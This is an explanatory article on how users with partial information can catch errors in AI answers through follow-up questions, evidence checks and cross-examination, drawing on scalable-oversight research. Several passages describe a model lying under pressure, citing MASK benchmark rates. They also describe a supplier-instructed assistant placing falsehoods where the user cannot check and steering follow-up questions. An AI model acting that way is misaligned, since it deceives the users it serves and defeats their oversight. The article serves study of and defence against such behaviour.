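# Detecting errors in AI outputs by follow-up questioning when the user has only partial information

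## The user, the system and the follow-up question

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give people answers they could not have produced themselves, including derivations in many steps, audits of long schedules, and summaries of documents they have no time to read. Often the user cannot fully check such an answer either, but can ask the system follow-up questions before deciding whether to accept it. How well this exposes errors depends on what the user already knows, why the answer is wrong, and whether anyone other than the system takes part.

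The owner of a small firm gives an AI assistant a ninety-page supply contract and asks for a summary. She has read only two clauses, on payment and on notice. The assistant summarizes both correctly, but it also tells her that the firm can leave on sixty days' notice at no cost. This is false, because a schedule near the end, which she has not read, sets a fee for leaving in the first three years.

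Her two clauses are her partial information, meaning what she can know or check about the output when she can't verify all of it. The follow-up channel is her ability to ask the assistant more questions. She is also the judge, who must decide whether the answer is right, though in many experiments a weaker model takes that role. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) separates evidence checks from clarifying questions. In an evidence check, the user tests the answer against something the system does not control, and a false claim has a known chance of failing the test whatever the system replies. A clarifying question, such as what "term" means in the notice clause, may help her decide where to look next, but the reply alone gives her no reason to accept the summary.

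### Three sources of a wrong answer

The false sentence about the fee could have come from a guess. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. If the contract summary contains an unstable guess like this, the owner has a fair chance of catching it by asking again in a new conversation. Disagreement between the two answers is a warning she can notice without any knowledge of contracts.

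The assistant may instead misread the contract consistently, for example by always applying the schedule to the wrong class of customer. This is a stable false belief, where "belief" implies nothing about an inner life. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty in language models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use the word for the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make such consistent errors. They took a model's default answer to a question, sampled fifteen more with some randomness, and counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all sixteen meant the same thing. In larger Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common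 or slightly more so. Those were small and mid-sized models answering trivia and science questions, so the trend may not carry over to contracts. Where it does hold, a better model will repeat a larger share of its remaining errors when asked again. A user can also reword the question, which Tan and colleagues' measure did not do. If the system still gives the same wrong answer however she asks, and supports it without contradiction, she needs something from outside the system, such as the schedule itself.

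The remaining possibility is misrepresentation, where the system states, implies or omits something so that the user will believe a claim the system has information against. Suppose the supplier runs the assistant and has instructed it to present the contract favourably. Ren and colleagues distinguish this from honest error by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its belief. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it contradicts its belief so that the listener will take the statement as true. Among ten models whose results they list, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of test cases (27%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63%). They wrote the prompts to induce lying, so these are not rates for ordinary use. They also counted only outright falsehoods, so a summary that omitted the fee would not have counted as a lie.

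A system that misrepresents what it knows can fit each reply to the question, which makes it harder to catch than one that is guessing. But it has the right information, and a question may bring it out. Ren and colleagues relied on this to measure beliefs, asking about the same fact again in neutral terms and without the pressure to misrepresent it. The owner can rephrase her question but cannot remove the supplier's instructions.

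Farquhar and colleagues object to calling such different mechanisms hallucination, and for the purposes of questioning they are right. They also list systematic failures of reasoning separately, though these present a user with much the same problem as a stable false belief. The owner, however, sees the same false sentence in every case and does not know which mechanism produced it.

### The protocols

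Much of the experimental evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker supervisor can judge a stronger system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes this problem as supervising AI systems more intelligent than people. Researchers in this field compare a few set-ups, called protocols, and the differences between them affect what a result means for someone like the owner.

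The user already questions a single system, the assistant that wrote the summary. She reads its replies and decides without anyone arguing the other side.

Researchers study follow-up questioning in an experimental setup called consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and a judge questions it. Experimenters often assign the answer and make it wrong half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran every question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and a wrong answer once, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

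In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it chose itself. This is closer to ordinary use, and a judge who always defers is right as often as the system is. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the system chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "open consultancy" to a 2024 proposal by Roger, who also wanted the system trained to convince the judge. Both studies leave out that training, so their judges face a less persuasive system.

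In debate, two systems argue against each other before a judge. People and weaker models have tended to judge better after hearing a debate than after hearing a single advocate who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Experimenters usually assign the two debaters opposite answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a looser form in which one system proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree.

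Cross-examination is questioning that aims to expose a contradiction or an unsupported claim, and the word has two senses in this literature. In the first, a separate examiner, either a person or another model, questions the system. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, advised participants to ask the model a separate true-or-false question about each possible answer and to reset the conversation between questions. In the second, an opponent in a debate questions the system while the judge listens. The opponent may know as much as the system, whereas the owner of the firm knows two clauses.

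A finding about consultancy is not always a finding about questioning. In Elasky and colleagues' open consultancy, the judge asks no questions. They dropped the judge's questions after preliminary runs with one model showed no significant effect on accuracy.

### What a reassuring reply is worth

Suppose the owner asks whether the assistant is sure that leaving costs nothing. The assistant politely explains how the notice clause works. The reply sounds good, but nothing in it shows that the assistant considered the schedule on page eighty-four.

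In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious chatbot, and varied whether the answers included an explanation. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. Links to sources and self-contradictory explanations both reduced reliance on wrong answers. Asking a follow-up question doesn't always prevent people from accepting a wrong answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), an experiment with misinformation planted in the chatbot's answers, reports that the users who relied on the chatbot most sometimes hesitated and asked further questions, then adopted the answer anyway.

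Saadat and Nemzer (2026) point out in *Certainty robustness* that a model without tools answers "Are you sure?" by continuing from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answer, without looking anything up. They also claim that models have no internal measure of certainty to consult. That seems too strong, because Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, found that large models' estimates of their own correctness track their accuracy to some extent. So a reassuring reply may carry some information, and it is possible to work out how much.

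The calculation needs a starting probability and two rates: how often the system gives a reassuring reply when its output is right, and how often it does so when the output is wrong. Say the owner thinks, from experience, that 80% of such summaries are right. Say 95% of right summaries draw a reassuring reply and 85% of wrong ones do too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a summary is right, given reassurance, is

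(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.76 / 0.93 ≈ 82%.

Her confidence has risen by two percentage points. If wrong summaries are followed by a reassuring reply only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.76 / 0.82, or about 93%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, and not on the quality of the reply. That ratio is about 1.1 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

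These percentages are made up, and real ones differ from model to model. Saadat and Nemzer challenged four leading models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". Some models gave up correct answers when challenged while others kept them, and initial accuracy did not fully explain the difference. An owner who knows that her assistant is usually right therefore still does not know how much to trust it when it stands by an answer.

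Asking the same system repeatedly helps less than it seems to, because its replies are not independent. If a stable false belief produced the first reassuring reply, it will probably produce the next nine. Ten independent reassuring replies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise the owner's confidence from 80% to about 91%; dependent replies should raise it less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured a related dependence by running the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off and comparing how often two wrong answers to one problem matched. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark, the rate rose from 38% to 51%.

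There is little room to improve on 95%, so the remaining question is what lowers the other rate, the share of wrong outputs that can still produce a reassuring reply.

### Two error rates

That rate is not enough to score a method of questioning, because a user who doubts everything catches every error but also rejects every good summary. Any test of questioning has to count both false acceptance (accepting a wrong answer) and false rejection (rejecting a right one).

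The figures above show why. Imagine 1,000 summaries, 800 right and 200 wrong, and an owner who follows one fixed rule throughout.

| Rule | Wrong summaries accepted (of 200) | Right summaries refused (of 800) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.44 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 800 | 200 | 0.17 |
| Accept if reassured, when 85% of wrong summaries reassure | 170 | 40 | 790 | 0.55 |
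| Accept if reassured, when 30% of wrong summaries reassure | 60 | 40 | 900 | 0.84 |

With the weak question, the owner catches 30 bad summaries but rejects 40 good ones, so she makes slightly fewer correct decisions than if she had never asked. Something similar happened in an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, knowing that it was right most of the time. They ended with 71% of answers correct, but would have had 75% if they had accepted the model's own answers.

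Accuracy alone can also mislead in the other direction, since an owner who never looks scores 80%. Elasky and colleagues therefore score their judges by macro-F1, the last column of the table. F1 combines how many of a given verdict's cases the judge finds with how often that verdict is right, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". A judge who always returns the same verdict scores zero for the other one. Like accuracy, macro-F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes, so it is better to have both error rates as well.

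How to weigh false acceptance against false rejection depends on the use. False acceptance leaves the owner with an unexpected fee, while false rejection leads the owner to spend an afternoon checking the contract or to pay a lawyer. Elasky and colleagues argue that when developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model, accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting right answers only withholds a reward. For users, however, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), on how people rely on chatbots when they search for information, argues that relying too little can do as much harm as relying too much, and that researchers have studied it less.

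Asking more questions does not guarantee a correct judgment, even when each one is a real check. Zhang and colleagues show that each additional check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, since the system may answer badly or the user may misread a correct reply. An owner who insists on twenty passed checks will accept few bad summaries, but may well reject a good one because she made a mistake on a single check.

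## How partial knowledge turns answers into evidence

Suppose the assistant's summary of the contract makes 40 separate claims, 4 of them false, and the owner has time to look up 10 in the contract itself. If she picks those 10 at random, she misses every error only when all 4 false claims fall among the 30 she leaves alone. For one false claim, the chance of that is 30/40. Once it has fallen there, 29 of the other 39 places are still unchecked, so the chance for the next is 29/39, and so on:

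(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30.

She therefore catches at least one false claim about 70% of the time. If the summary contains a single false claim, such as the one about the fee for leaving, she catches it only 25% of the time.

Both figures hold only if the false claims are as likely to fall inside her sample as anywhere else. Suppose she can check only 10 of the claims, because the rest concern schedules the supplier has not sent her, and the supplier's assistant has this information. An assistant instructed to mislead her can keep those 10 claims accurate and put all 4 falsehoods among the other 30. She then has no chance of finding a falsehood, even if she checks all 10 claims repeatedly and asks the assistant fifty questions about them.

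The number of questions therefore matters less than coverage, randomness and secrecy. Coverage is the share of claims that the user could check. Randomness means that she is equally likely to check any of those claims. Secrecy means that when the system commits to an answer, it cannot predict which claims she will check.

Honest mistakes are easier to catch, because the assistant isn't placing them on pages it expects her not to know. If its errors fall evenly across the summary, the 10 claims she can check are as good as a random sample, and the 70% holds. That assumption is probably optimistic, because a dense schedule on page eighty-four is both easier for the assistant to misread and less likely to be among the pages she knows.

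Auditors have long relied on keeping some of their checks secret in advance. The rules summarized in *Fraud Risk Resources*, from the PCAOB, which oversees company audits in the United States, require auditors to make part of their testing unpredictable, for example by selecting items outside their customary range or arriving unannounced. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to spot-check an AI provider's computations that also relies on secrecy, because a cheating provider does not know in advance which blocks of the computation a customer will verify. The owner can easily lose this advantage if she begins by telling the assistant that she has read the clauses on payment and notice, because that reveals where it needs to be accurate. She should also draw her sample only after the assistant has finished the summary, and check it against the contract itself, not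 the assistant's description of the contract.

Sampling claims from the summary doesn't test for omissions, though. If the assistant leaves out the fee, the summary contains no claim about it to sample. To catch an omission, she would have to pick clauses from the contract and look for each one in the summary.

### What a clean sample is worth

Suppose none of the 10 checked claims turns out to be false. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the whole document is to be reliable after such a result. The owner estimated earlier that 80% of such summaries are right. A good summary always passes, and a bad one with 4 false claims passes 30% of the time, so a pass raises her confidence to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30), or 93%. If a bad summary contains only one false claim, a pass raises her confidence to only 84%. In the earlier calculation,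 a weakly informative reassuring reply raised it to 82% without her looking anything up.

A pass is also weaker evidence when the document is longer. In one of Bańka and Chudziak's examples, an unreliable document contains 2 false claims and a reviewer checks 5 claims. Such a document passes 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. If the reviewer starts from even odds, a pass makes them 82% confident in the short document but only 53% confident in the long one. To keep at least 80% confidence, they have to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. The effect is much weaker if the number of false claims grows with length. When a fifth of an unreliable document's claims are false, confidence falls only from 82% to 76%.

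A system can thus make a few errors harder to find by surrounding them with true statements. If the user asks for a shorter answer, the same ten checks cover a larger share of it. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed their figures by simulating reviews of claims from two fact-checking datasets. But their simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so the experiment tests little beyond the arithmetic.

Similar statistics apply when a user wonders whether to stop checking an assistant altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies an old rule of thumb that the number of error-free checks needed to be 95% confident that an error rate is below some figure is about 3 divided by that figure. For an error rate of 0.85%, that means checking 352 drafts without finding an error. Few users will have checked that many drafts from any assistant.

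A user with a hint about where the errors are can find them faster than by random sampling. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated verifier had accepted. They found that 2 of the 89 claims drawn at random were wrong, compared with 3 of the 11 that a second AI judge had disputed. Eleven claims are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 57%), but a reviewer with time for only a few checks would still benefit from including some disputed claims. However, a system that misrepresents what it knows may also influence what looks suspicious, so a user who checks only what she suspects might catch many errors or none, and she can't tell which.

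### Checking a conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues try to combine the two approaches in a theory of when a person with limited time can justifiably accept a claim by questioning the system that made it. In their main example, an AI system proposes a conference timetable and claims that it has no conflicts. This is true only if the records show that the speakers and room for each session are free at that time, and no speaker or room appears in two sessions at once. The organizer doesn't have time to check the whole timetable, but he has the records.

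Suppose the timetable lists a speaker called Lee for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organizer asks whether Lee can attend both. The system must point to the two entries, and the organizer compares them with the original records. The check fails whatever the system replies, because the recorded times overlap. Asking what the two sessions are about would only be a clarifying question and would add no evidence.

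Asking about Lee was partly luck. To have a known chance of finding a conflict, the organizer writes a complete list of requirements before the conversation begins, so the system's replies cannot change it. Each of the ten sessions needs one availability check, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions needs two checks, one for a shared room and one for a shared speaker. That makes 100 requirements. In each round, he draws one at random and asks the system for the relevant records. If the schedule has any conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each draw has at least a 1% chance of picking a failed requirement.

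Zhang and colleagues describe such a check with three numbers:

- The false-pass bound, q, is the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a check that the user carries out correctly. For the schedule it is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99.
- The execution bound, c, is the lowest probability that the user carries out the check correctly, whatever the system has just replied. For the organizer, who will sometimes misread a time, they assume 0.9.
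- The response bound, a, is the lowest probability that an honest system answers a legitimate question well enough for a true claim to pass. It is below 1 if the system sometimes cites the wrong record for a session that has no conflict.

A false claim fails whenever the draw lands on a broken requirement and the organizer makes no mistake. The probability of this is at least c(1 − q), which is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Even if every mistake he makes lets the claim through, a false claim passes with probability at most

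1 − c(1 − q) = 0.991.

The response bound does not appear here because a poor answer cannot help a false claim pass a check that the organizer carries out properly.

### Adding up the evidence

The organizer keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/0.991, or about 1.009. A failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. He chooses δ, the highest probability of false acceptance he will tolerate, and accepts the schedule once the evidence value reaches 1/δ. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. He also sets a budget of rounds to reflect his limited attention, and rejects the schedule if the budget runs out before the value reaches the threshold. A rejection therefore does not necessarily mean that he has found a conflict. Clarifying questions use up rounds without changing the evidence value.

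Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that if the claim is false, the evidence value has at most a δ probability of ever reaching 1/δ, however the system adapts its answers. To see why, imagine a betting game in which the organizer starts with one coin and stakes everything he has on each check passing. If the check passes, his holding is multiplied by 1/0.991, and if it fails, he loses everything. When the claim is false, the check passes at most 99.1% of the time, so his average holding after a bet is at most 0.991 × 1/0.991 = 1 times what he had before. He therefore cannot gain on average, however many rounds he plays and whatever the system has told him.

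His chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%. If it were greater, he could stop as soon as he got there, and his average holding would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 coin, which is more than he started with. That is impossible in a game where he cannot gain on average. Mathematicians call a quantity that cannot rise on average a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching a high value.

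This kind of guarantee suits a conversation, where nobody knows in advance how many questions there will be. The organizer can check the evidence after every round and stop at any time, provided he accepts only when it reaches the threshold. An ordinary statistical test with a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if the user keeps sampling until the result looks good. The rounds don't need to be independent, as long as the 0.991 bound holds after every possible conversation. The randomness comes from the organizer's draws, so a stable false belief doesn't protect the system, even though it can produce any number of reassuring replies.

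*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses a similar threshold to decide when an automated workflow should release its output, but its evidence comes from a verifier's scores. Cho and Sun collect wrong answers that received unusually favourable scores and count a new score as evidence only to the extent that it stands out from those. The method needs no list of requirements, but its guarantee depends on how closely the collected wrong answers match the case at hand, whereas the 1% in the schedule example follows from the list itself.

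Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the probability that a true claim from an honest system is accepted. The bound is the product of a × c over all the rounds needed to reach the threshold, provided that those rounds fit within the budget. If the system always answers adequately (a = 1) and c is 0.9, a true claim has at least a 90% chance of passing one check and at least an 81% chance of passing two.

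To get the probability that the schedule is right, the organizer again needs Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence value with a starting estimate. If 80% of such schedules are right, and he accepts 80% of right schedules and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted schedule is right about 98% of the time. If he accepted only 12% of right schedules and still 5% of wrong ones, the figure would be about 91%.

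### Why twenty questions are not enough

Each passed check multiplies the organizer's evidence value by about 1.009, so he needs 332 passes to reach a value of 20. Zhang and colleagues give him a budget of 20 rounds, and 20 passes in a row raise the value only to about 1.2. His review therefore rejects every schedule, good or bad.

Most of the 332 checks are due to the 1% chance per draw. Lijo's rule of thumb gives 3/0.01, or about 300, and the organizer's own mistakes account for the rest. Some of the checks are also avoidable, because the organizer draws from the full list every time and may check the same requirement repeatedly. If he crossed off each one as he went and never made a mistake, 95 checks would give him a 95% chance of finding a single conflict, and 100 would be certain to find it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Random draws with repetition are therefore a poor way to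 check a timetable with a list of this length. Sampling makes more sense when the list is too long for anyone to get through, but a single error is then even harder to find.

Far fewer passes are needed when errors come in groups. If every bad schedule broke at least 10 of the 100 requirements, 32 passes would be enough. But the organizer would need some reason to assume this, and the assumption fails when a careful system has made a single mistake.

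In real conversations, the organizer also wants to follow up when he notices something odd in a reply. Such a question has no known chance of exposing a conflict, because the system's earlier answers may have led him towards harmless entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix, before each round, a probability that the next question will be drawn at random from the list. Otherwise, he can ask whatever he likes based on the conversation. Even if all his follow-ups are useless, the random questions still give him a minimum chance of catching a false claim. The system receives the question but not how he chose it, so it cannot answer only the random questions carefully.

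With a random share of 20%, each round catches a conflict with probability at least 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0018, and the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663. The increase is this large because the calculation covers the worst case, in which the system has steered every follow-up and none of them catches a conflict. In practice, follow-ups may well find most of the errors, as checks on disputed claims did in the cardiology review, and a follow-up that exposes a conflict ends the review at once.

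### The shortest and longest useful review

Even if the organizer had time for 332 rounds, a schedule with no conflicts would have a guaranteed chance of less than one in a quadrillion of passing them all with c at 0.9. With 20 checks, that chance is still only 12%. To accept at least 80% of good schedules, he can run at most two checks, but the limit on false acceptance requires 332. More time would not let him meet both requirements. He would have to become far more accurate, making fewer than one mistake in about 1,300 checks.

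These figures are pessimistic because the theory assumes that any mistake the organizer makes will lead him to accept a false claim or reject a true one. In practice, an organizer who misreads a time in a sound schedule may still record a pass. The true rates could be much better than the guaranteed ones, but the theory cannot show that they are.

A few months earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) had described an ideal version in which both error rates fall exponentially as the exchange gets longer. It requires a verifier who can confirm valid answers and identify errors before fatigue sets in. If the verifier can make a mistake in any round, only the false acceptance rate keeps falling.

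The tolerance for false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks for a review, and the tolerance for false rejection sets a maximum. When each check is strong, a range of lengths satisfies both limits. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a correctly executed check catches a false claim at least 80% of the time. The reviewer starts at 98.5% reliability and loses a tenth of a percentage point with each round. The targets are at most 10% false acceptance and 20% false rejection. Two checks bring false acceptance below 5%, and false rejection stays within its limit through the eleventh check, so any length from two to eleven works, and a reviewer who stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient would stop at two.

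Time pressure narrows this range because a reviewer who divides a fixed amount of effort among more checks gives each one less care. In a version of the example that includes effort, raising the total from 20 to 180 units made each check more reliable, which increased the longest useful review from four checks to ten. The shortest useful review stayed at two checks.

### A check that finds any error half the time

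The schedule is hard to check because a single conflict could be in any of 100 places. Some tasks allow a check that is much more likely to reveal a single error. Zhang and colleagues use the example of multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The system claims that the product of A and B is C, and the user tests this with a method Freivalds published in 1977.

To check whether C is the product of matrices A and B, the user tosses a coin for each column of C and adds up the columns that came up heads. The user then works out the same sum from A and B by adding up the corresponding columns of B and multiplying A by the result, which avoids computing the full product. If C is right, the two answers agree. If one entry of C is wrong by 3, they differ by 3 whenever that entry's column is in the sum, which happens half the time. Several errors can cancel out, but whatever the other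 tosses are, including a column with an error gives a different discrepancy from leaving it out, so the answers can agree in at most one of the two cases. A wrong product therefore passes at most half the time, regardless of the size of the matrices or where the errors are.

In the worked example, the matrices are 20 by 20 and the reviewer has 120 units of effort. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The system supplies the intermediate results, and the reviewer recomputes them with an exact arithmetic tool. Zhang and colleagues compare five random checks with one full multiplication. Their formulas also give the results for four and six checks, with the effort divided equally.

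| Review | False acceptance, at most | Acceptance of true claims, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |

A full multiplication would expose any error if the reviewer did it correctly, but the example assumes that this happens only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product might still get through. Each random check is much weaker, but a wrong product has to pass all of them. Four checks are not quite enough, and six leave the reviewer less effort for each and more chances to make a mistake, so five is the only number of checks that works.

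This result depends heavily on numbers that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. They assign each procedure a cognitive load, which is how much a person must read and keep in mind to carry it out. The full multiplication has a load of 0.20 and the five random checks together have a load of 0.06, even though the checks require three quarters as much arithmetic (11,700 operations against 15,600). If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, its false acceptance rate would fall to 3.4% and it would also meet both targets. The example shows that several small checks can do better than one complete check, but it is still unknown whether they do for real people.

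A user with A, B and C can also run the matrix check on the finished product without asking the system anything, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The mathematics of the task and the user's coin tosses are enough to detect a mistake, and the system's replies only help to locate it.

### What the guarantees assume

This research had no human participants. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a second model as the verifier, but these did not use the threshold rule and provide no evidence about human reliability. The execution bound is a demanding assumption because it must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the system gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. A good average across participants would therefore not be enough to establish it.

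*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest measurement. In the study, 125 people judged step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and tried to find the faulty step in the wrong ones. Participants who read the solutions as plain text detected 73.5% of errors. Those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram detected 85.6% and were slightly faster (58 seconds per question, against 65). Changing only the presentation thus raised detection by about twelve percentage points, and in a chat the system usually controls the presentation.

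Even the better figure is below the 0.9 that Zhang and colleagues assume for the organizer, and far below the roughly 99% behind the five matrix checks. A reviewer who was right 85.6% of the time and wanted to accept at least 80% of true claims could make only one check. The comparison is loose because these participants read whole solutions, which is harder than comparing two times on a timetable. Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 contained a planted error, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how often people reject right answers.

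The other large assumption is that there is a list of requirements to check. A timetable breaks down into requirements almost mechanically, but most of what people ask chatbots for does not. The owner of the firm could list the clauses of her contract and check a random few against the summary, but a summary can reflect every clause correctly and still mislead her about what matters. If she asks the assistant to draw up the list, it may leave out the schedule it misread. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgments and tasks where the evidence is unavailable. Even where a list exists, the checks depend on accurate records. If Lee has changed her plans and nobody has updated the file, an answer can pass the check and still be wrong.

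The guarantee is also limited to a single review of one fixed claim. If the organizer finds a conflict and sends the schedule back, the revised version needs a new review, with its own 5% risk of false acceptance. If he reviews ten flawed versions in a row, his chance of accepting one could reach 40%, assuming the reviews are independent. Many people use chatbots this way, asking for corrections until nothing looks wrong.

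Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how well people check claims. One group would review a whole claim in a single pass. A second would work through small checks, with all the evidence laid out and indexed in advance. A third would work through the same small checks but have to ask the system for the evidence. All three groups would have comparable claims and records and the same tools and budget. Time spent thinking of questions or looking up records would count towards that budget. The researchers would assign people to the groups at random within each level of expertise.

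Comparing the single pass with the indexed evidence would measure the effect of smaller checks. Comparing indexed evidence with evidence on request would measure the effect of the questioning itself. The second comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on follow-up questions, because the theory does not establish that a conversation is better than a well-organized file. The main outcome would be how false acceptance and false rejection change as the researchers allow more rounds within the same budget. They would also record each question, the evidence supplied, the check performed and the reason for stopping. If longer reviews rejected more true claims, these records would show whether the system had failed to provide usable evidence or the participants had misread it.

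## Questions that look for contradictions

The checks so far all need something outside the conversation, such as the contract or the conference records. A user who has nothing to look up can still compare the system's answers with one another, because a false claim should eventually contradict something else the system says. For example, the assistant has already told the owner that leaving the contract is free. Suppose she then asks what each schedule covers, and it mentions a fee for leaving in the first three years. Without opening the contract, she can tell that at least one of the two statements is wrong.

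Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, turned this idea into an automatic procedure, which they modelled on the cross-examination of witnesses in court. One language model, the examinee, has made a claim. A separate examiner, which can be the same model with different instructions, questions it in three stages:

- The examiner receives the claim and writes some opening questions, which the examinee answers one at a time.
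- The examiner reads the answers and decides whether it has follow-up questions. This repeats until it has none left or reaches a limit of five turns.
- The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, as happened in 9% to 15% of examinations, the claim counts as rejected.

In the paper's example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner first asks, among other things, who the god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee now names Hymenaeus as the god and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the original claim.

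### How many errors cross-examination caught

Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (queries from real users), and LAMA and PopQA (simple facts phrased as queries). They tested GPT-3, an early ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, all now very old. Precision was the share of rejected claims that were wrong. Recall was the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected, so the false acceptance rate is one minus recall. With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, recall ranged from 76% to 84% and precision from 82% to 87%.

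They compared this with simpler methods, such as asking "Are you sure?" or telling the model in advance to answer "I don't know" when unsure. ChatGPT answered 77.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and we can use that figure to convert the published precision and recall into numbers of claims.

| Method (per 1,000 TriviaQA claims) | Wrong claims rejected (of 228) | Right claims rejected (of 772) | Wrong share of accepted claims |
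|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| "Are you sure?" | 41 | 10 | 20% |
| "I don't know" if unsure | 152 | 160 | 11% |
| Three cross-examinations | 184 | 34 | 6% |

Asking the model whether it was sure missed most of its errors. Cross-examination caught more than four times as many, and rejected far fewer correct answers than telling the model to say "I don't know" did. For GPT-3, Cohen and colleagues could also use the probability the model assigned to its own answer. On LAMA, using this probability caught 86% of the wrong claims, but only 39% of the claims it rejected were wrong.

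It is less clear how much the follow-up questions contributed. On Natural Questions, a single GPT-3 examination had an F1 score of 68.5 with follow-ups and 68.3 without them. Cohen and colleagues report a large drop without follow-ups, from 78.0 to 68.3, but the 78.0 comes from the vote over three examinations, so the vote seems to account for almost all of the difference. Across the four benchmarks, follow-ups improved a single GPT-3 examination by 0.2 to 3.9 points. They may still matter as a source of variety, since the three examinations differed only in their follow-ups.

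An examiner might also reject a claim without finding any contradiction, because it can already produce the right answer. This does not seem to explain much of the result, because ChatGPT caught a slightly smaller share of errors when examining the much weaker LLaMA-7B than when examining itself.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, and in about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered some of the questions wrongly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee repeated that it has eight and added that three edges meet at each. This describes a cube, whereas an octahedron has six vertices. The added detail was wrong but fit the false claim, so the examiner had no contradiction to find. Cohen and colleagues suspect that models sometimes contain whole sets of false facts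 that agree with one another.

### Deciding in advance what would count as a contradiction

An explanation gives a questioner more to check than a single claim does. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that reads a multiple-choice question along with a model's answer and explanation, and breaks the text into short statements of the form subject, predicate, object. It turns connected statements into a yes-or-no question and records the answer that would be consistent with the model's explanation. The system can ask about anything in the explanation, whereas earlier methods mostly altered the original question, for example by swapping the people in it or inserting adjectives.

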